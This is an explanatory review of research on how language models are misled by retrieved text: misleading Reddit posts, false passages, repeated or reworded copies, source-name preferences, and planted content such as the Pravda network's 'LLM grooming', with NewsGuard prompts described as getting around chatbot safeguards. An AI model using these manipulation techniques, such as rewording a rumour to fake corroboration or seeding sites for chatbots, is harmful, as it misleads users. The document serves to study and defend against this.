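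Later work qualifies this in one respect, because for GPT-5 the content of a supporting text does matter. A different team, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), asked seven models in *The Facade of Truth* to rate their belief in false claims from 1 to 5. GPT-5 rejected the bare claims, with average ratings of 1.19 for obvious falsehoods and 1.94 for subtle ones. Adding carefully fabricated evidence raised the averages to 2.86 and 3.91, while cruder fabrications had almost no effect. A convincing fake is therefore much more dangerous than a bare assertion. The obvious falsehoods are the better test of memory, because GPT-5 could reject them from what it had learned, and its average rating for them stayed just below the midpoint of the scale when the careful evidence was added.

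Relevant, true documents can still mislead newer systems. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added factual documents that answered a slightly different question from the one asked. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3. The same problem occurs when researchers haven't added the documents. In nearly a third of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified, the chatbot had found a source on the right topic with different details. One question came from a BBC Hindi article that put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, but models answered from English sources that gave 10–12%.

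Models' preferences among named sources are a separate question, which *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) takes up.

### Reddit posts as evidence about political claims

RAGuard matches the social media problem more closely because its evidence is real posts written by people. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, collected 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024, with verdicts from PolitiFact. They reduced PolitiFact's six-point scale to true and false, leaving out the intermediate ratings. About half the claims are true.

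For each claim, GPT-4 produced search keywords, and the researchers collected the top ten results from a Google search restricted to Reddit. This gave them 16,331 documents with an average length of 161 words. They then showed GPT-4 each document with its claim and asked whether it agreed with the claim based on the document. They labeled a document supporting if it led GPT-4 to the correct verdict (16.4%), misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong one (11.1%), and unrelated if GPT-4 found nothing in it for or against the claim (72.5%).

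"Misleading" therefore describes a document's effect on a model, not whether its author lied, and many of these posts contain no outright falsehood. In two cases, a post used the same words as a claim but did not show whether the claim was true. A model took one user's complaint, "Is it normal to be taxed this much?", as confirmation of a claim about a tax rise. In the other case, a model treated a post that mentioned a cost of 300 million dollars as support for a claim about 300 *billion*.

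Eight models then judged the claims as true or false under five conditions. In the first, the "zero-shot" of the title, the model gets no documents. In the next two, the system searches the whole collection and retrieves either the most similar document or the five most similar. In the last two, the researchers skip the search and supply documents already linked to the claim, of all types in one condition and only misleading ones in the other.

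| Model | No documents | Top 1 retrieved | Top 5 retrieved | Linked, all types | Linked, misleading only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 56.9% | 52.7% | 49.7% | 53.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 61.1% | 36.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1% | 56.7% | 57.6% | 52.4% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 46.0% |
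| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 52.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 50.1% | 38.3% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 51.9% | 33.4% |

Every model did best with no documents. Ordinary retrieval caused a modest loss, averaging 3.4 points with one document and 4.6 with five. For o4-mini the loss was under one point, which is too small to distinguish from chance with this number of claims. These losses occurred even though the prompts included a warning that the context might be irrelevant or wrong.

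The drops in the last column are larger but harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues chose those documents because they had misled GPT-4, so some of the drop comes from the selection. But the effect extends beyond GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash largely agreed with GPT-4's labels on a sample, and most of the other models lost more accuracy than GPT-4o did. Claude had the best score without documents, but its score fell by more than half with them, so its knowledge did not protect it.

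Retrieving more documents also raised the chance of including a misleading one. The top result was misleading for 21.3% of claims, and at least one of the top five results was misleading for 44.8%.

RAGuard suggests that a Reddit search on its own is a poor way to check a politician's claim, and that the models tested did not discount the posts enough. It does not show that retrieval in general makes models worse at checking facts, because its collection had no newspapers, official statistics or fact-checks. The claims were also old and prominent enough for training data to cover many of them, which favoured answering from memory.

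The researchers also tested Corrective RAG, a method that uses a small evaluator to score each document's relevance and searches the web when the evaluator's confidence is low. Llama 2 scored 37.2% with this method, compared with 50.6% without documents. They did not report a score for Llama 2 with plain retrieval, so Corrective RAG may still have improved on that. But scoring relevance seems poorly suited to filtering out these documents, because they mislead by being relevant.

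Four people attempted a sample of 64 claims, first from general knowledge and then with a document for each. The two with little political knowledge improved with the documents, and the two with more expertise did about as well as before. The models got worse on the same sample. Four people are too few to show how well humans do in general, but their results suggest that a careful reader can get some use from these posts.

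### Clean, mixed and false passages

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) measures how often retrieved text changes a model's correct answer to a wrong one, which RAGuard leaves open. Yigit-Sert first asked models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, without retrieval. GPT-4o answered 74 correctly, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. She then repeated the questions with three passages in the input. The clean passages came from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote the false ones to contradict the correct answer.

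Her main measure is the *parametric override rate* ("parametric" refers to knowledge stored in the model's parameters):

POR = |E| / |W|

W is the set of questions the model answered correctly without retrieval, and E is the subset of W it got wrong after reading the retrieved passages. W excludes questions the model got wrong without retrieval, so errors caused by a lack of knowledge don't count as overrides.

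| Passages in the input | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two clean, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One clean, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

The most surprising figures are in the first row. GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 correct answers when given only clean passages, and 42 when given three false passages (last row). The change from clean to false text therefore accounts for a net 14 of the 42 losses.

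Some of the Wikipedia passages probably lacked the answer, because software chose them and cut each to its first three or four sentences. This may explain why they lowered accuracy so much. Yigit-Sert's confidence scores support this explanation. She graded the wording of every wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite), and GPT-4o's average was 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three clean ones. Since the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers after clean passages must have averaged 0.4 or less. Most were therefore hedged, and many may have been statements that the passages did not settle the question. Such a statement is still a loss to a user who would otherwise have got the right answer, but it does not assert a falsehood.

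The models sometimes asserted falsehoods after they were given false passages. In one example, a model correctly answered that the human brain has 86 billion neurons, both from memory and with clean passages, but changed its answer to 97 billion when two of the three passages were false. In another, three false passages led to a confident answer that a pen is more useful than a sword in a physical fight. Some correct answers stayed the same despite false passages, such as that Harvard is older than Newton's laws of motion.

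The results are harder to interpret because the prompt instructed the model to use the passages to answer and, if they conflicted, to choose the most reliable information. When all three passages agreed on something false, a model that repeated it was arguably following the prompt. Developers of real products also have to decide how to word this instruction. Telling a model to stick to the sources reduces invention but makes it more likely to repeat false claims from them. The study used 100 questions and two models, so the exact percentages could easily shift in a larger one.

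### Newer models and repeated searching

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested 13 models, up to GPT-5, in nearly 670,000 trials. They asked a question with a numerical answer, told the model that a named news site had given a certain figure, and asked again. The claimed figure was a third, half, one, two or three times the true one, so most of the claims were false.

Newer models were more likely to keep a correct answer when they met a false claim. GPT-5 kept it 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But newer models were no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. The rank correlation between a site's reliability and how far the model's answer moved would be 1 for a model that always moved further for a more reliable source. It was 0.03 for both GPT-5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no model exceeded 0.06.

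Across all models, 21.3% of trials ended with a wrong answer moving closer to the truth and 22.1% with one moving further away. The high share of false claims partly explains why these figures are similar, so they are not estimates for ordinary searches. When the researchers asked the models to rate the news sites' reliability, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with an established set. The models therefore had some information about which sites deserved trust, but they made almost no use of it without a prompt to consider it.

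This is progress on the part of the problem that matters less for the Marlow Street question. Keeping its existing answer when retrieved text contradicts it protects a model only if that answer is correct. On breaking news, the model has no correct answer to keep, so it must judge how reliable the sources are.

In all of these experiments except *Lazy Grounding* and the news audit, the model receives a fixed text. A current assistant can search again when something looks wrong, which ought to help. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested this by generating four small artificial internets with 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events. The models could search and read articles in up to 100 rounds. In half the trials, the researchers placed one plausible false article at the top of the first results and left all the true articles available.

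With the false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of o3, an earlier reasoning model, fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. The models hardly searched more than before, with GPT-5 averaging 6.45 tool calls per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. They also remained confident in their wrong answers. In a small comparison, people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the true articles contained enough information to answer the questions. GPT-5.4, a newer model, showed a similar weakness as a research agent in *DRNOISE* (2026), where its score fell from 81.7% to 15.7% after one misleading document was added.

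Shah and Ozgur gave the models a bare prompt, whereas a commercial product may include instructions to compare sources. They also removed every question that GPT-5 could reliably answer without searching. Their results therefore apply to conflicts between documents and don't show whether a model that searches repeatedly would use a correct answer it already knew to detect the false article.

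## Source rank and repetition

A model with no stored answer about a new event, such as the fire on Marlow Street, has to choose among the texts it retrieves. Besides their content, it can consider who wrote them and how many writers agree. *Source credibility* is how far a statement's origin, apart from its content, gives reason to believe it. *Corroboration* is support from several sources that reached the same claim independently. Copies of a claim from one source repeat it without corroborating it. A model has a *repetition bias* if it favours a claim because the claim appears more often in its input, even when every appearance goes back to one source.

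### Why copies are not witnesses

Suppose that, before anyone reads a post, the odds that asylum seekers started the fire are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Suppose also that a post making the accusation is twice as likely to appear if the accusation is true as if it is false. (Both numbers are invented.) Under Bayes' rule, each independent post then doubles the odds:

odds after k independent posts = (1/9) × 2^k

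Five independent posts raise the odds that the accusation is true to 32 to 9, a probability of about 78%. If one person wrote a post and four others copied it without checking it, the four copies would have appeared whether or not the accusation was true. Only the original doubles the odds, so they rise only to 2 to 9, or about 18%.

In this calculation, a more credible source has a larger factor, and a reader can multiply the factors of sources that corroborate each other. Suppose the newspaper's report about the battery charger is 20 times as likely to appear if the accusation is false. One post and the report together bring the odds to 2 to 180, or about 1%. A model that mistakes the four copies for separate witnesses gets 32 to 180, or 15%, which is higher than the 10% it started with. The post and its copies together outweigh the report, even though the model gives the report a much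 larger factor than any single post.

A repost usually adds no evidence, because the person who shares it has seen only the post. A neighbour might share it because she saw something herself, but a bare repost does not record what she saw. Posts from coordinated accounts can be even weaker evidence than copies of an honest post. If somebody runs fifty accounts to blame asylum seekers for any fire, the posts are about equally likely whether or not the accusation is true. The factor for the whole batch, including the first post, is therefore close to one, and the probability should stay near 10%.

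Many cases lie between copying and independence. Five residents might write their own posts after talking to the same man outside the hostel. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for the number of independent sources that k partly dependent ones are worth:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the sources' errors. With ρ = 0.5, the five residents count as 1.67 independent posts, which raises the probability to about 26%. At that correlation, any number of people repeating the man's story counts as fewer than two independent posts, so the probability stays below 31%. The formula is exact for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. For yes-or-no reports like these, it slightly overstates the value of the extra posts.

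In one test in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), 16 reports all descended from a single piece of evidence. A method that treated them as independent gave ranges that contained the true value 40% of the time, compared with 86% for a method that tracked the reports' origin. This shortfall disappeared when each of the 16 reports had a separate origin.

Readers sometimes can't tell from the posts alone whether a claim comes from several witnesses or just one person. Five residents who saw a man with a petrol can could post the same text as one person who invented him and posted from five accounts. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) prove in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that no method can always recover the sources from the text if different sets of sources could have produced the same text. They also note that whether a post counts as independent evidence depends on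 the claim. A post that copies the accusation but adds the poster's own photograph of the flames is new evidence of a fire, but not of who started it.

News outlets copy one another too. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the links they checked came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many of the matching copies and the software detects only similar wording. When the researchers had a language model reword 200 articles, the software linked none of the new versions to the originals.

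### How models rank kinds of sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested the effects of source credibility and repetition on 13 open-weight models, whose parameters are public. The models came from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters.

Each test showed a model two tables about the same invented person, building, event or other subject. The tables differed in only one value. In one example they gave different birth dates for a woman named Sarah Kim, and the model had to pick one. Because the subjects were invented, no model could have learned the answers in training. The researchers made 7,440 such pairs and attributed the tables to invented sources: government bodies such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, local newspapers, people with common American names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505.

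They measured the effect of the sources with a *source preference* score:

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

P(A | C) is the probability that the model gives to answer A when the tables have no sources, and P(A | C′) is the probability when each table has one. The score is the second probability minus the first, so it leaves out how probable the answer was without sources. If a model gives a birth date 50% without sources and 62% when its table is attributed to a newspaper and the conflicting table to a social media user, the score is 12 percentage points. The researchers averaged the score over all pairs and showed each pair in both orders, because the order of the tables affects many models' answers.

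Together, the models ranked government first, newspapers second, and persons and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The order held when the instruction was reworded. This result is compatible with the very weak link that Ashkinaze and colleagues found between a news site's reliability and its influence, because a model can respond to the difference between a registry and a username without telling a reliable news site from an unreliable one.

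All 13 models also preferred a table with any source to one marked "No source available". A claim from an unknown username therefore had an advantage over a similar claim with no source.

The models also tended to side with the larger social media account when the researchers gave one account between 1 and 99 followers and the other between 1,000 and 999,999. Newspapers with a higher circulation had the same advantage, but it vanished when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models were not just favouring larger numbers. A follower count is poor evidence about a fire because it does not show whether the account's owner was near it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that some models favoured sources with fewer followers.

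The researchers also offered a third answer, "Can't be answered". This is the best choice when two tables conflict and neither has a source, yet seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 3%. Only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than 50%, at 59.4%. Adding sources made little difference for most models, and the preference for institutions remained.

### When repetition reverses the ranking

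Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against social media users who agreed with each other, in three arrangements. For each arrangement, they measured how much the average source preference changed when the extra user or table was added.

| Social media side | Number of users | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 2 | 33.90 |
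| One table that names both users | 2 | 6.17 |
| The same user's table, shown twice | 1 | 30.04 |

Every model switched to the social media side when that side had two tables, whether or not the second table came from a second user. The models still preferred the government source when a single table named both users.

Repeating the table had a large effect on the models even without a second user, while adding a second user had little effect when the table appeared once. A careful reader would give the duplicate no weight and would treat the first two arrangements alike, because they contain the same two users and the same claim. The models also mostly favoured a claim that appeared twice without attribution over a claim that appeared once with a named source.

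Liu, Zhou and Wang found a similar effect in ordinary prose from the web. They kept the same 160 words in the same order and changed only whether a model received them as one record or four. Across four open-weight models, splitting one source's text into four records raised its influence by 10 to 33 points, and merging four sources into one record lowered their influence by 9 to 32 points. How search software packages a thread on X could therefore matter a good deal, since five replies by one person might reach the model as one document or five.

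Schuster and colleagues instructed the models to identify the sources for each answer, assess their credibility and disregard simple repetition. This reduced the bias, but only the largest Llama model consistently returned to its original ranking.

### Training a model to discount repeats

Schuster and colleagues had more success with *distillation*, in which one model learns to reproduce another's answers. The teacher was Gemma-3-4B in its original state. The student was the same model with a small set of additional trainable weights. Each training example came in two versions, *U*, with two conflicting tables, and *R*, with one of them repeated. Training minimised this loss:

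L = λ · D(teacher on U ‖ student on U) + (1 − λ) · D(teacher on U ‖ student on R)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second trains the student to answer the version with repetition as the teacher answered the version without it. With λ = 0.2, the second term has four-fifths of the weight. A final 200 training steps used only the first term, to protect the original preferences.

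Training used newspapers and people as sources, while the tests used government bodies and social media users. When the original model chose between a government source and unattributed text, repetition shifted its preference by 45.9 points. After training, and with a prompt to assess credibility, the shift fell by 79.2% to 9.55 points, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. Against social media users, the shift fell by 78.3%, from 33.2 points to 7.2.

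The training carried over to new kinds of sources, which is encouraging, but the researchers tried it on only one small model. The duplicated tables were also exact copies, which ordinary software could have removed beforehand. The tables contain nothing about how the users learned Sarah Kim's birth date, so the experiment cannot show whether the trained model would still respond properly to independent witnesses.

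In the wider study, the models had to choose an answer without first writing out any reasoning, and in most tests they could not decline. The facts and sources were invented, the two values were equally plausible, and the tables removed differences in style. These choices isolate the effect of the source, but they also mean that the size of the shifts is a poor guide to what an assistant would do with real posts.

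### Rewordings and stated origins

Metales and colleagues used sentences instead of tables and included two commercial models. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, attributed them to invented outlets, and asked four models whether each claim was true. In some tests, they added a note that the reports were reprints or rewrites of a single story. The table shows how often each model accepted the false claims.

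| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with note | Three rewordings | Three rewordings, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

The two small models behaved much as Schuster and colleagues' results would suggest, though they did not always accept more claims when given more copies. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so repetition could have little further effect. With three copies, the change in how many claims Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted could be due to chance, and once it had the note, it rejected or declined to judge every copied claim. But it accepted all the claims when three outlets worded them differently, which is not unreasonable if nothing reveals that the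 articles share a source. Anyone who rewords a rumour can therefore make it look corroborated.

Paraphrases of a single document can change even more answers than distinct documents do. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models sets of web documents that opposed their initial answers. Paraphrases eventually reversed 70% to 77% of the answers, while distinct documents reversed 63% to 68%. However, models that changed their answer needed fewer distinct documents than paraphrases to do so. Asking the models to reason step by step shifted the probabilities by less than half a point, which suggests that the lack of such reasoning in *Whose Facts Win?* may not explain its results.

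Some newer models do much better when the input states where each report came from. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, compared two messengers who passed on the same observation with two who each had a separate one. Having separate observations shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42, but in another arrangement of the evidence it shifted GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. The researchers also tested whether models act on a source's record. Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.8-27B could both identify which of two sources had been right more often, but swapping the two records changed Grok's choices by 73 points and Qwen's by none.

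Shao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that current models can weigh repeated reports correctly. They gave models six reports from two sources and told them how reliable the reports were and exactly how much they depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the correct probabilities. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three fully dependent reports as about 2.9 independent ones, when they should have counted as one. An instruction to count each source once helped Haiku in that case, but it made Opus and Sol less accurate when a source's reports were independent, because it made them discard good evidence.

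On X, nobody supplies these figures. Post authors can also lie about their sources, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that a claimed origin changes how much weight models give evidence, even when nothing authenticates that origin. However, Metales and colleagues did not find a significant effect when they falsely described copies as independent reports. For the best models, missing information about who copied whom seems to be a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic.

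Asking several models does not solve this if they all read the same posts. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups of AI agents read one shared feed. They accepted rumours more than half the time, both under majority voting and when another model with access to the original material reviewed the result.

Software can instead remove suspected copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and let phi4 see only one report from each group of likely copies. Without this filtering, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% of those spread by copying and 14% of those spread by rewording, but its acceptance of true claims also fell by 2.4 points. To catch the rewordings, the software checked whether a later report mentioned any new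 people, places or organisations. Adding invented details partly defeated this check, and the share of false claims accepted rose to 34%. The researchers have no solution for outlets that agree on a false claim without copying one another, which is also how a careful campaign on X would work.

### When the source outweighs the content

Source preferences also affect agents that search and choose on a user's behalf. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers, and identified the websites each model favoured among results that met the same requirements. They then examined pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where the agent chose exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the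 agents chose the worse result 68% of the time (the median across models and subjects). With the sites reversed, they chose it 2% of the time.

The researchers swapped the site names and addresses but kept the text of each result, to separate the effect of a shop's name from real advantages it might have that the listed requirements leave out, such as easier returns. The favoured name raised a result's chance of selection in every model and subject, by 2.5 to 64.7 points. They also showed how training can produce such a preference. They trained three small models on examples in which an invented shop had the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose that shop in 70% to 75% of cases where the products were equally good.

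The names of news outlets have a similar effect. Khan and colleagues gave models three articles about the same event, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and asked them to choose one. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes strengthened their preference. The models also showed sensible preferences, favouring a medical journal for a medical paper but not for one on computer vision.

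Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it was given the full name, but in only 53% when it was given the X handle @apfactcheck. The model apparently did not associate the handle with the organization. They warn that an impostor could exploit this weakness by choosing a handle that resembles a trusted name more closely than the real handle does.

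A writer can also gain influence by sounding rigorous. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which one participant disagreed with the others about a figure. A bare claim had almost no effect. A plausible description of the method made that participant much more influential, and adding statistics increased the effect further. Mathematically impossible statistics still produced about 74% of the increase that valid ones did, although the models could often spot the error when they reviewed the claim alone. Prompting the models to check the numbers also lowered their trust in valid statistics.

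### Models that already rank posts low

A model that ranks social media below newspapers has some protection when one post contradicts one article, but the protection depends on how strongly it prefers newspapers. Gemma-3-4B originally favoured government sources over social media users by 3.4 points, and repetition shifted its answers by 33.2. An audit that compared one post with one official record would show the right ranking but not how easily a second copy reverses it. Adding copies and rewordings until the answer changes would be more informative.

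The ranking also has no effect if the model receives excerpts without their sources, in which case the model may follow the most relevant text. Nor does it help when all the retrieved texts are posts, because a low rank does not stop a model from believing a post when there is no better source to compare it with. The models in *Whose Facts Win?* ranked social media users last among the named sources, but still preferred them to no source.

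A model also shouldn't always side with the institution. Schuster and colleagues do not present their ranking as the correct one, and they point out that outside interests can capture institutions and that individuals are sometimes more credible. On Marlow Street, the first accurate reports might well come from residents. If five of them separately filmed smoke coming from the loading bay, their posts would corroborate one another and deserve more weight than a mistaken official statement. A model that gave every post a low rank and ignored every repeated claim would treat their videos the same as five copies of the rumour.

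## Missing information and planted falsehoods

In the first hour after the fire on Marlow Street, no newspaper had reported on it, so a search for the cause could find only the rumour. A question for which a search finds little or no reliable material is called a *data void*. Many data voids are not created deliberately. For example, a reporter may still be making phone calls, or the town may have no reporter.

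*Planted content* is material that somebody publishes so that search systems and chatbots will pick it up and repeat it. The practice is also called "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for "large language model"). Someone who copied the accusation against the asylum seekers to fifty websites that hardly anyone visits, hoping that chatbots would find it there, was planting content. The person who first made the accusation was not planting content if he only wanted to stir up his followers.

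Since early 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether missing information or planted falsehoods better explain chatbots' false answers, mostly in connection with Russian claims about Ukraine. If planting is the main cause, AI companies should find and block the sites responsible, but if missing information is the main cause, it would help more to have journalists cover neglected subjects. Audits have reported that chatbots repeat these Russian claims in 5% to about 70% of answers, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers chose their questions.

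### The case for planting

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. (It has no connection with the older site Pravda.ru.) Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. In March 2025 the network became the centre of the dispute through NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard is a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

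1. The network publishes a huge amount for almost no human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated its output at 3.6 million articles a year, while one of its English-language sites had an average of 955 visitors a month.
2. It uses search engine optimisation to push its pages up the results, and it spreads each claim over many sites that look independent.
3. Chatbots that search the web repeat claims that the network has spread.
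4. Therefore the network is causing chatbots to repeat them, and probably exists for that purpose.

There is some evidence of intent. John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows what he hoped for, but NewsGuard does not say that he runs the network.

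For the third premise, NewsGuard took 15 false claims the network had spread and put each to ten chatbots in three wordings. An "innocent" prompt asked neutrally about the claim, a "leading" one assumed it was true, and a "malign" one tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, about a third repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no answer either way. Donald Trump's app Truth Social had never been available in Ukraine, but when NewsGuard asked why the country's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned it, six of the ten chatbots explained his supposed reasons. One chatbot cited three of the network's articles.

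The last step is the hardest to accept because the network writes nothing original, so a chatbot could have found the same claims on a state broadcaster's site or in an influencer's posts. Of the 450 answers, about 151 repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to one of the network's false stories. At least 95 of the false answers therefore had no such link, although two of the ten chatbots never cite sources.

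A chatbot's answer can contain a claim from the Pravda network without linking to the network, because the claim can arrive through an intermediary. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia contributors using the network's sites as references. A chatbot that retrieved one of those Wikipedia articles could repeat the claim and cite only Wikipedia. The claims may also have entered the models' training data. NewsGuard discusses both training data and search as routes, but its audit did not separate them.

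### The case for data voids

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation that falsehoods are planted. Of their 13 prompts, five came from NewsGuard, three concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five asked about details too obscure for anyone to have debunked, such as particular stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. On 22 April 2025, the team put each prompt to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network.

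Their argument for voids also has four steps:

1. If planting worked, chatbots would cite the network in answer to all kinds of prompts.
2. They cited it only in answer to narrow ones. The obscure prompts produced 20 of the citations and NewsGuard's prompts, which were also quite specific, produced the other 14.
3. The network translates pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, so it does not seem to be aiming at gaps.
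4. Therefore chatbots cite the network because they can find nothing better.

The first premise sets too high a standard for planting, because a planted page has to compete with every other page on its subject and will usually lose if the subject is well covered. If planting worked only where there was little competition, it would produce the same pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found. The third premise has a similar weakness, because a network that translates everything will fill some voids without aiming at them. The finding that there were no citations for the broad claims also rests on only three prompts, though the team asked each one 32 times.

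Scarcity explains the citations better than it explains the false answers. Copilot produced nearly all the citations of the network, but about 14 of the 21 false answers came from Gemini. Only four false answers cited one of the network's pages in support of the false claim. In the other 17, the chatbots may have found the claim elsewhere or made it up. Alyukov and colleagues say they cannot rule out invention, but note that several chatbots supported the same false claims, which is unlikely if each made them up independently.

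Most of the answers that cited the network without supporting its claims included a warning, but about a third presented its articles as among several "conflicting reports". Readers of those answers would reasonably assume that the matter was unsettled.

### How the prompts produce the gap

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 12.4% | 8.2% |
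| Counted as repeating a false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |

Chatbots linked to the network at fairly similar rates in the two audits, but the rates at which they repeated falsehoods differed by a factor of almost seven. Most of that difference must come from something other than how often the network appeared.

The wording of the prompts is probably a large part of it. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood, and some of the malign ones included instructions for getting around its safeguards. A chatbot that writes a fake news story on request has failed a safety test, but it may not have mistaken a planted page for evidence. NewsGuard reported one combined rate for the three wordings, so its figure does not show how often a merely curious user would have received a false answer.

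The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim "only with a caveat urging caution", whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. If a chatbot had written that asylum seekers reportedly started the Marlow Street fire, but that readers should treat this with care, NewsGuard would have counted the answer as misinformation and Alyukov and colleagues might well not have.

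The later date may also have helped the chatbots. By 22 April, NewsGuard's widely cited report had been online for more than six weeks, so the companies had had time to respond. Publishing the report's examples had also helped fill the gaps in information it found, because anyone searching for them could now find a debunking.

A small formula shows how the mix of questions affects any overall figure. If *s* is the share of an audit's questions that fall into voids, then

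overall rate = s × (rate in voids) + (1 − s) × (rate elsewhere)

In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, 34 of the 320 answers to narrow prompts (10.6%) cited the network, as did none of the 96 answers to broad prompts. Because 77% of the answers were to narrow prompts, the overall rate was 8.2%. A different mix of prompts could have produced any rate from zero to 10.6% without any change in the chatbots. Estimating how often ordinary users encounter these citations would require knowing *s*, the share of their questions that are on narrow subjects, and only the AI companies have the data to estimate it.

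The largest audit so far is closer to ordinary use. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes software that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, put them to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers aligned with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives, and the share was lower for ordinary questions about the war. When an answer presented the Kremlin's view of events, the answer also cast doubt on it more than half the time.

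The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers only questions from known data voids, which are subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly mention. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. "Repeated" includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia or cast doubt on it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about 34% of all its answers. Claude did so in 28%, or about 20% of all its answers.

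### Why both accounts can hold

GDI asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Russian state media said it had, but according to GDI it had not. In one answer, Mistral simply confirmed the capture. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and said it could find no independent confirmation. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence, so a single attempt would have been a poor test.

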